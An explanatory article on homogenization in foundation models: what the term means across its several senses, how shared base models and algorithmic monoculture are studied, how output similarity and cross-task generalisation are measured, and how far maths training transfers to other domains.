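# Homogenization in foundation models: what the term means, how cross-task generalisation is measured, and how far one model's strengths and failures spread

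## From one model per task to one model for many tasks

A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Before these models, a company sorting film reviews and another classifying news stories by topic would usually each have trained their own system. Now both are likely to start from the same model, or from one of a handful. This consolidation is called homogenization. As a result, one model's strengths and faults can appear in many products. Whether they do depends on what the pretrained model contains and how much of it remains after adaptation.

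### Weights, training data and error rate

A model of this kind is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. It takes in a sentence as a string of numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces an output, such as the probability that the sentence is favourable. During training, a program sets the weights by running the model on examples, called the training data. For each example, it measures how far the output is from the right answer and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the gap. It repeats this a very large number of times.

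Researchers then test the model on examples kept out of training. The error rate is the share of answers it gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. Improvements are often easier to judge by error rate. When accuracy rises from 82% to 92%, the error rate falls from 18% to 8%, which removes more than half of the mistakes.

In the older approach, people had to label examples for every task, such as by marking each review as favourable or unfavourable. Labels cost money, which limited how much training data any one task could have.

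### Pretraining and features

Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, because the answers are already in the raw text. Bommasani and colleagues give the example "I like ____ sprouts". A program hides a word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap, and training raises the probability of the hidden word (presumably "Brussels"). Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a Google language model, this way. They used 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia, and selected 15% of the word pieces in each passage for the model to predict. OpenAI's GPT models are trained on a similar task, predicting the next word from the words before it.

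The model's features are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. BERT-base, the smaller of Devlin and colleagues' two versions, represents each word piece with 768 of them. Most features have no obvious meaning to a human reader, but Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported one that does in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a model only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. One of its 4,096 features nevertheless tracked the mood of the text. A cut-off on that feature alone sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with an error rate of 7.70%, compared with 7.12% for a classifier that used all 4,096. The feature probably emerged because an angry reviewer tends to stay angry, so tracking mood helps the model predict what comes next.

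The same model did badly at judging how close two image captions are in meaning. Radford and colleagues suspected that captions about sea turtles differed too much from product reviews, the only text the model had been trained on. This limitation is why the definition of a foundation model includes "broad data".

Why should features that help to predict words also help with other tasks? Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, start from the observation that many classification tasks are really sentence completion. Add "This movie is" to the end of a review, and the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word carry the verdict. Add "This article is about" to a news story and the next word gives away the topic. They then proved that a simple classifier working from a model's next-word probabilities can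 achieve a loss (a standard stand-in for the error rate) of at most

τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here τ is the loss that would remain even with perfect next-word probabilities, and ε is how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor. B limits the size of the classifier's weights, and γ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the pretraining text covers the task's text. If better pretraining cuts ε to a quarter of its value, the second term halves. If the task's text makes up only a thousandth of the pretraining text, the second term is about 32 times as large as with a perfect match. This is a worst case, in which all of the model's prediction errors fall on that thousandth.

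Saunshi and colleagues also tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features, which reached 87.5% accuracy on film-review sentiment and 90.7% on sorting news into four topics. Retraining the model for each task raised accuracy to 91.4% and 94.5%, so the features already contained most of what the two tasks needed. The theory does not fully explain these results, because the features that did best in the experiment are not quite the ones the proof covers.

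### Ways of adapting a base model

A base model is the shared pretrained model from which developers make other models or systems. Bommasani and colleagues describe foundation models as unfinished, and adaptation fits them to particular tasks. Adaptation methods differ in how much of the base model they change.

BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, can be adapted to different downstream tasks. One is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. Another, sentence inference, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Random guessing would get about half of the answers right on the first task and a third on the second.

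Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The developer puts the task into the input and gets the answer from the model's predictions. With BERT, that could mean adding "This movie is ____" to a movie review and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" for the blank. Larger models can take an instruction in ordinary language, sometimes with a few solved examples.

Linear probing also leaves the base model unchanged, but it adds a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the features. For BERT-base, the classifier needs 768 weights for each possible answer, so training adjusts only 1,536 weights for sentiment and 2,304 for inference.

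Light fine-tuning changes a small part of the base model. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) describes one version. Many steps inside BERT compute Wx + b, multiplying the input x by a grid of weights W and then adding constants b. These constants are called bias terms (unrelated to prejudice), and BitFit trains only them and the classifier on top. The bias terms make up 0.09% of BERT-base, or roughly 100,000 numbers.

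Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Devlin and colleagues adapted BERT this way, with one new output layer for each task.

Ben-Zaken and colleagues ran three of these methods on both tasks, along with a control in which they trained an equal number of weights picked at random from the whole model:

| What training changes in BERT-base | Share of weights | Film-review sentiment | Sentence inference |
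|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (classifier on top only) | 0% | 81.7% | 42.4% |
| Weights picked at random | 0.09% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Bias terms (BitFit) | 0.09% | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| All weights | 100% | 92.0% | 83.5% |

The 42.4% in the first row is not far above guessing, but it probably understates what BERT computes. For classification, BERT summarizes the whole input in one list of features. Devlin and colleagues warn that this summary means little before fine-tuning, because pretraining used it for a different task, predicting whether two passages were adjacent in the original text. A low probe score shows that a simple classifier could not read the answer from those features, but the information may still be somewhere in the network.

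The BitFit row makes that reading more plausible. Changing about one weight in a thousand raised accuracy on inference by 39 points. Ben-Zaken and colleagues take this as support for the view that fine-tuning mostly exposes what a model learned in pretraining and teaches it little that is new. The random control fits that view too, though it shows that bias terms are a good choice of weights to train but not the only one. But full fine-tuning does seem to add something when there is enough labelled data. On a separate question-answering test, BitFit did better than full fine-tuning when labelled examples were few and worse when they were plentiful. The table is consistent with this, since full fine-tuning does better only on inference, where the training set had 393,000 examples, compared with 67,000 for sentiment.

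The share of weights is the most relevant column for judging how alike two adapted systems are. A sentiment system and an inference system made with BitFit have more than 99.9% of their weights in common. Full fine-tuning produces two separate models of 110 million weights each, which start from the same weights and then diverge to some degree.

### From separate systems to general-purpose models

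Bommasani and colleagues trace the shift over about thirty years. When machine learning spread through AI in the 1990s, the same learning algorithm could serve many applications, but experts still had to write features by hand for each hard task in language and vision. Around 2010, deep neural networks began to learn features from raw pixels and text.

Word vectors were an early component that many language-processing systems with little else in common could share. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word and is learned from unlabelled text. A word's vector did not change with context, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a lender.

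Models that represent words in context followed, including BERT (2018). Devlin and colleagues reused the whole pretrained network, where earlier systems had often reused only a layer of vectors, and set new records on eleven language tasks. Starting from the pretrained model, researchers could reproduce each result in at most an hour on a single one of Google's specialised processors, which was a strong reason not to build from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues report that using BERT became the norm in the field after 2019. However, each task still had its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

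GPT-3 (2020) could do passable work on many tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for, given only a plain-language prompt, so those tasks no longer needed a separate copy of the model for each one. It had 175 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many as BERT-base. CLIP (2021) combined images and language in one model.

The general-purpose models of late 2026 handle a much wider range of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and others on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's model as one for complex coding and analysis. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists work from prerelease testing that would once have required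 separate systems: software migrations, the design of three working electronic devices, two open problems in the physics of black holes, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can get Mythos.

### Benchmarks and correlation

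Comparisons like these rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that different models are tested the same way. GLUE, an early language benchmark, has nine tasks, including the film-review and inference tasks above. The 206 tasks that Kan and colleagues use are also a benchmark.

High benchmark scores can mislead because benchmarks tend to favour work that is easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to the test, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They tried AI models on tasks that staff at their research organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next versions of both models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee,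 although they top its index of AI capabilities.

Whether a model that does well on one benchmark also does well on another is a question about correlation. Suppose that several systems have each taken two tests, with scores x on the first and y on the second. The correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the average scores and Σ means a sum over all the systems. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that systems above average on one test are above average on the other, in close proportion. Near 0, one score gives no straight-line guide to the other, and a negative value means that high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Devlin and colleagues report these accuracies:

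| System | Sentence inference | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best results before the first GPT | 80.6% | 93.2% |
| Network using ELMo, an earlier pretrained model | 76.4% | 90.4% |
| First GPT | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| BERT-base | 84.6% | 93.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.7% | 94.9% |

The averages are 82.08 for inference and 92.66 for sentiment. BERT-large is 4.62 points above average on inference and 2.24 above on sentiment, so it adds 4.62 × 2.24 ≈ 10.3 to the numerator. All five rows together give a numerator of 24.5 and a denominator of 28.4, so r is 0.86. Two rows weaken the correlation. The first GPT is average on inference but well below average on sentiment, while the best earlier results are below average on inference and above it on sentiment. The correlation is 0.97 between inference and a third GLUE task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Five rows are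 far too few to support a general conclusion, and two of them are different sizes of the same model.

Two models can rank differently from one measure to another even when scores on those measures are highly correlated. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

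Each list can also hold one model's results on a set of questions instead of the scores of many systems, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two models answer the same questions and the correlation between their lists is near 1, they fail on nearly the same questions, which their overall accuracy does not show.

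## What homogenization means

The 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" summed up the importance of these models in two words, emergence and homogenization. By homogenization, Bommasani and colleagues meant that developers were coming to build machine learning systems in the same way across many areas of application. They described three steps, and at each one developers shared more and specified less by hand:

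| Step | What applications came to share | Example | What training now supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The learning algorithm | Logistic regression | The rule for doing the task |
| Deep learning | The architecture, or layout of the network | Convolutional networks, common in image recognition | The features |
| Foundation models | The model itself | GPT-3 | Abilities such as picking up a task from a prompt |

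Sharing a model is different from sharing an algorithm or an architecture. Logistic regression, for example, turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Two hospitals that use it still fit separate weights to their own patients, so a mistake in one hospital's records affects only that hospital's model. If both hospitals adapt GPT-3, they start from the same weights and any errors those weights contain.

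By 2021, homogenization had gone furthest in language processing, where almost all the best models were adapted from a few, such as BERT and T5. Researchers in other fields were starting to share an approach by applying the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT-3, to images, speech, protein sequences and organic molecules.

An improvement to a shared model such as BERT could help every system adapted from it. Fields with little data for their own tasks, such as medicine and law, stood to gain a great deal from sharing a model. Bommasani and Liang add in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that developers can focus their efforts to improve robustness and reduce bias on a few models and spread the benefits widely. But a fault in a shared model can also reach everything built on it, which makes the model a single point of failure.

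The Stanford report is inconsistent about how often adapted models inherit a foundation model's flaws. In one passage it claims that all adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw, which was a conjecture in 2021. In another it claims only that AI systems "might" inherit the same biases, and its ethics chapter allows that developers could remove an unwanted behaviour during adaptation.

### Why emergence adds to the risk

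The Stanford report uses "emergence" to mean behaviour that training induces and nobody explicitly built. Its main example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to take on new tasks from a prompt. Nobody had expected this ability when OpenAI built GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2.

Bommasani and colleagues call aggressive homogenization "risky business" because many companies that adapt the same foundation model may unknowingly take on the same faults. They compare the model to a component used in many cars or aircraft, where one manufacturing fault can have severe consequences across an industry. But engineers design such a component for a known purpose and can test it for that purpose. A foundation model's developers train it without a particular task in mind, cannot fully explain how it works, and discover some of its abilities only afterwards. Its weaknesses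 are just as hard to list in advance.

In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt accepted both themes but thought that the Stanford report had not fully worked out their implications. He also defined emergence differently, as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity, as when ice melts above a certain temperature. One of his examples is arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 models after only a thirtyfold increase in size.

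On this definition, the problem is mostly timing. A new ability can appear suddenly, and Steinhardt estimated that it then takes six months to five years to become ubiquitous. Institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. He argued that homogenization slows the response further. The shared models depend on enormous collections of text and images that are hard to change, and by the time a problem is clear, society may rely on the models too heavily to start again.

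This is in tension with the claim about leverage, because if one repair to a shared model helps everyone, sharing should speed up the response to a new problem. Both are probably right, but for different faults. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter and protect every customer at once. A fault that comes from the pretraining data is much harder to remove, and companies that run their own adapted copies would have to replace those copies too. Steinhardt's argument is strongest for faults of this kind.

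### Four senses of the word

Researchers now use "homogenization" for at least four things. One is shared methods, as when linguists and biologists both use Transformers. Another is shared models or data. For example, Bommasani and colleagues note that models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often learn the same shortcuts, such as using green grass in the background to recognise a cow. A third is shared outcomes for people, as when every employer turns down the same applicant. A fourth is similar outputs, as when chatbots from different companies answer a question in nearly the same words.

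Even the Stanford report uses the word in more than one way. Its introduction defines homogenization by how developers build systems, but its ethics chapter applies the word to the consistent rejection or mistreatment of individuals. Later work has broadened the term further. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) groups correlated decisions with the finding that ChatGPT makes individual writers' stories more creative but less varied as a group. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, uses a single definition that covers convergence in outputs, processes and architectures, and specifies that this convergence harms competition and resilience. That definition makes harm part of the meaning, although whether homogenization is harmful is an empirical question.

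An invented example shows that each of the four can occur without the others. Suppose the same 100 people apply to two employers, each of which publishes a job advertisement and rejects 20 applicants. If the decisions are unrelated, about four people will be rejected by both employers (0.2 × 0.2 × 100).

| What the two employers do | Shared methods | Shared model or data | Same people rejected | Similar text |
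|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains its own network, of the same design, on its own records | Yes | No | No, about 4 | No |
| One trains a decision tree and the other a neural network on the same purchased records, to fill different kinds of job | No | Yes | No, about 4 | No |
| Neither uses software, but human recruiters at both reject the 20 people without a driving licence | No | No | Yes, all 20 | No |
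| Two models with different designs and training data write the advertisements, and both ask for a "motivated team player" | No | No | No, about 4 | Yes |

Different forms of homogenization often occur together, and one may cause another. But evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. For instance, counting the companies that use the same base model doesn't show whether their systems reject the same people.

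### The costs of a shared method

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) focus on shared methods, which they call unification, and ask whether one approach should dominate machine learning. Their title refers to the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer.

Physicists value unified theories partly because they explain more with fewer assumptions. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, accounts for several laws that scientists previously had to accept separately. Fishman and Hancox-Li doubt that Transformers offer anything similar. Researchers could not explain why these networks work so well, and a single model that handles many tasks may rely on a few common mechanisms, or it may be closer to many separate models combined. Fishman and Hancox-Li do grant a practical benefit, since people who work on images can now borrow techniques from papers about language.

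They weigh this against several drawbacks. When a model seems to work everywhere, engineers are more tempted to skip consulting people who know the field, and so to reuse the model where it doesn't fit. Research also becomes path-dependent, meaning past choices make the alternatives harder to try. Software, skills and published results all favour neural networks, so a rival method for classifying images would start at a large disadvantage even if it were based on a better idea.

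Fishman and Hancox-Li give some evidence that a field can misjudge the methods it favours. When researchers gave older convolutional networks some of the engineering improvements found in Transformers, the older networks became competitive on large image datasets. Homogenization also creates a problem for scientists in other fields who use machine learning. Agreement between two unrelated methods is better evidence than one method's answer, but scientists can only compare methods this way if a second one works tolerably well.

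None of this proves that the neglected methods are better. As Fishman and Hancox-Li acknowledge, the only way to find out would be to invest as much time and energy in them.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Research on hiring and lending often uses a different term, algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define it narrowly as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The analogy is to farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest if every field has the same crop. In their mathematical model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from a single vendor, and if both use the vendor, they get the same list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing the vendor's ranking can lower the average quality of the people hired, even when that ranking is more accurate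 than the firms' own.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to include systems that are merely built in similar ways. Their example is the software colleges use to manage enrolment, which has between five and ten prominent vendors with very similar methods. Two colleges that use different vendors could belong to a monoculture in this sense.

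The wider definition includes component sharing, the use of the same training data, base model or other part in several systems. In the 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues propose that component sharing leads to outcome homogenization, in which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every system they meet. They measure its extent by comparing how often all the systems fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably increased outcome homogenization, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. They also note that outcome homogenization can arise without any monoculture, as it does with the recruiters and the driving licence.

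Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition describes an extreme form of sharing, in which everyone uses the same entire system. That system doesn't have to be a foundation model. If every bank bought its credit scores from one company, the banks would form a monoculture even if the company used plain logistic regression. Heavy reliance on one foundation model also need not produce a monoculture in this narrow sense. If a thousand companies each fine-tuned their own copy of the same base model, no two would be using the same algorithm, so they would count as a monoculture only on the wider definition.

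Later papers use the term in different ways. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) keeps it for cases in which one algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type, and questions whether this raises the risk of people being shut out everywhere. A table of terms in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with a quite different definition, in which people's choices and preferences become alike. That wording comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's introduction, where they describe a common worry about music, films and television. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applies the term to models whose outputs agree strikingly often, whoever uses them. Raghavan co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one with Kleinberg, so even someone who helped define the term narrowly has not kept to that definition.

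### Similar outputs from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied similarity in language models' outputs. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions from records of real chatbot use and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness.

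To compare the answers, they used an OpenAI model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96. Identical texts score 1, and answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

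Single models tended to repeat themselves. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and when asked to describe some iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues also found that two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the match is weak evidence of convergence between developers.

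The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues is a request for a metaphor about time. They described the 25 models' 1,250 answers as forming two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this result using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which is more concentrated than two clusters would suggest. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics in a separate experiment with 15 newer models.

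Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. Answers to different questions have a typical similarity of about 0.11, but any two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format, which raises their score. A fairer comparison is between answers that respond to one question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models therefore converge more than the shared question explains, with two to three times as many pairs above 0.8, but the gap is far smaller than a baseline of 0.11 implies. Jiang and colleagues now warn in a revised version of their paper that its random pairs are not a matched baseline.

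Neither team has measured how similar people's answers would be. Human writers might also favour comparing time to a river, a comparison that goes back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, did compare models with people, though on a different question. They asked whether a model's output is narrower than the human writing it probably learned from. They call this narrowing generative monoculture, and define it as

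Dispersion(h(x) | x ~ P_gen) < Dispersion(h(x) | x ~ P_src)

P_src is the distribution of human texts and P_gen is the distribution of the model's texts. The function h gives the attribute being studied, such as whether a book review is favourable. Dispersion is any measure of spread, such as entropy. Ten reviews split evenly between favourable and unfavourable have an entropy of 1 bit, while ten favourable reviews have an entropy of 0.

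Wu and colleagues took 742 books with ten reader reviews each from the website Goodreads, and had language models review the same books. They scored each review's sentiment and averaged the scores for each book, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Who wrote the reviews | Share of books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, after pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
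| Llama 2 Chat, tuned to produce answers that people prefer | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The pretrained model's figure was close to the human reviews' figure, so most of this narrowing seems to come from later training. Wu and colleagues suspect training on human preferences in particular, because people tend to like positive text. Instructing Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person helped somewhat, lowering its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%.

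Narrowing can also be useful. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers did on 100 easy programming problems, but the models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that people who use AI coding assistants are writing code that is more uniform in style, while their overall approaches stay varied. The findings may differ because of who chooses the approach. Wu and colleagues left the whole problem to the model, and the 2026 paper predicts that approaches will converge more when people delegate the strategy as well as writing the code.

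Generative monoculture is a narrowing of one model's outputs relative to its training data, so it is not in itself a similarity between models. But models whose outputs narrow in the same direction become similar to each other. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both tended to praise books.

### What the different measurements address

| Measurement | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| The share of top benchmark places held by one kind of network | Shared methods |
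| The number of systems built on each base model | Shared models or data |
| Whether a flaw in a base model survives adaptation | An effect of sharing a model |
| How often every system fails the same person, compared with chance | Shared outcomes |
| Error agreement, or how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong | Similar outputs |
| The similarity of embeddings | Similar outputs |
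| Scores on held-out tasks, and correlations between benchmarks | None of the four directly |

Developers keep held-out tasks out of training so that they can use scores on them to measure how far a model's abilities extend. These scores, like correlations between benchmarks, are indirectly relevant to homogenization, because developers have a reason to use the same model if it does well at many things.

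Error agreement and shared outcomes are different, though easily confused. Two models can choose the same wrong answer to an exam question without affecting anyone. Their agreement becomes a shared outcome only when both answers are used to decide something about the same person. Interpreting error agreement also depends on what Jo and colleagues call the null model, the assumption about how often independent models would agree. If some questions are harder than others, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones.

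## Testing a model on tasks left out of its training

Cross-task generalisation means doing well on a kind of task that was left out of training, such as sentence inference after training that included no inference problems. A developer who wants to build many products on one base model needs to know how well it will do on such tasks. Ordinary test scores don't show this, because they measure performance on new examples of a task the model was trained on, as when researchers train a model on 10,000 film reviews and test it on 1,000 others.

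Researchers measure cross-task generalisation by keeping some tasks out of training and comparing the model's scores on them with those of a control, usually a similar model that did not have the training being tested. They can adapt one pretrained model to a varied set of small tasks, train a model on many tasks while leaving out whole families of tasks, or train a model further in one domain and see how its scores change in others.

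### One model adapted to many small tasks

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) set out an early test of this kind for image models in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. The benchmark, VTAB, has 19 tasks. Seven use ordinary photographs, such as pictures of pets or flowers, four use satellite or medical images, and eight involve the layout of a scene, such as counting objects or judging how far away a car is.

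The researchers take a pretrained network and fine-tune a separate copy for each task on only 1,000 labelled examples. They then measure each copy's accuracy on test images and average the results:

score = (1/19) × Σ (accuracy on each task after adaptation)

Developers are not allowed to pretrain on any of the 19 tasks, or even on their unlabelled images. Zhai and colleagues treat the average score across the tasks as an estimate of how well a model would do on any task that people can solve by sight alone.

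The control, a network with no pretraining, averaged 42.1%. Pretraining on ImageNet's labelled photographs raised this to 65.6%, and the best label-free pretraining method reached 59.6%. The label-free methods were far behind ImageNet labels on ordinary photographs but slightly better on scene layout. Zhai and colleagues infer that a network trained to name objects learns to ignore some features needed to understand a scene.

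A model's ranking on VTAB depends on the mix of tasks. Scene layout makes up 42% of the average only because eight of the 19 tasks are of that type. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that the order of 32 models on VTAB changed depending on which groups of tasks were included in the average.

### Training on instructions and holding out task families

VTAB requires labelled examples for every new task, but researchers can instead describe a task to a language model in words. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) introduced Natural Instructions, a collection built from existing datasets and the instructions their creators had written for paid workers. According to the paper, it was the first to show that such instructions help a model with new tasks.

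*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes a stricter test with a Google model called FLAN. The researchers grouped language datasets into clusters by type of task and held out one cluster, such as sentence inference. They fine-tuned a model on instructions for all the other clusters, then tested it on the held-out cluster with an instruction but no solved examples. They repeated this for each cluster they wanted to test. Holding out the whole cluster matters because a sixth inference dataset would not be a very new task for a model already trained on five.

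FLAN, with 137 billion weights, did substantially better than the same model before instruction training. It also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no solved examples. The first comparison is better evidence for instruction training, because FLAN and GPT-3 also differed in other ways. Adding more task clusters to the training improved scores on the clusters left out, but only large models benefited from instruction training.

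*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports similar results for T0, a model trained with several differently worded prompts for each dataset. T0 often outperformed models many times its size, up to 16 times according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023).

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, expanded the approach to more than 1,600 tasks. As *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) describes, the English part has 757 training tasks of 60 types and 119 test tasks of 12 other types. To score such varied tasks in the same way, researchers use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order. If P is that series as a share of the model's answer and R is its share of the reference,

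ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-L can give an individual wrong answer a high score. Suppose the reference is "the second sentence contradicts the first" and the model writes "the second sentence supports the first". They share five of six words in order, so the score is 0.83. Wang and colleagues still found that ROUGE-L agreed well with human ratings across a variety of tasks.

### Transfer gain and negative transfer

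Many recent studies train a language model further in a single domain, often maths, and test it in others. The transfer gain on a held-out task is

G = score after training − score of the control

A negative gain on a held-out task is called negative transfer. Suppose that training in maths changes a model's scores on four held-out tasks by +12, +8, +1 and −9 points. The average gain is 3 points, but the model got worse at the fourth task, and the standard deviation of the gains is about 8 points. A company that builds on the model for the fourth task experiences only the loss, so a study should report the spread as well as the average.

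Averages can also hide worse results on individual problems within a single test. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained only on maths with one trained on several domains, using 30 problems from the AIME maths competition and 64 attempts at each. The model with broader training did better overall, but it did better on only 16 of the problems, worse on 11 and the same on three.

### Does training in maths help elsewhere?

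Maths is a popular training domain because a program can check the answers. There are two main ways to use it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for each correct answer. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and gives each one an "advantage",

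A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that question and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the question has no effect.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same maths problems and the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base. Both methods greatly improved its maths, from an average of 27.7% to 49.8% with fine-tuning and 53.8% with reinforcement learning. The results outside maths were very different:

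| Held-out test | Base model | Fine-tuning on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% (+13.3) | 57.7% (+15.1) |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% (−7.8) | 40.6% (+10.9) |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% (+57.9) | 65.4% (+54.7) |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% (−2.8) | 40.2% (+2.6) |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% (−8.3) | 28.2% (+18.2) |
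| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 38.2% (−29.5) | 74.0% (+6.3) |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% (−26.9) | 70.0% (+0.8) |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% (−33.4) | 40.7% (+5.0) |

Reinforcement learning improved all eight scores, while fine-tuning lowered six of them. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 14.2 points, but only 8.4 without planning. The planning score rose from 10.7% to over 65% after training in maths, which may be partly because the base model was not giving its answers in a usable form.

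Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that makes this problem worse. They express each gain as a percentage of the base model's score, average these percentages, and divide the average for other domains by the average for maths. A second fine-tuned model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had nearly the same average as the model in the table on the four reasoning tests outside maths (45.2% and 45.3%), but its index was 741.5, compared with 68.6 for the model in the table. The index was so high because the second model's planning score had risen by 548% from a very low start and its maths gain, the denominator, was tiny. Differences in percentage points are easier to interpret.

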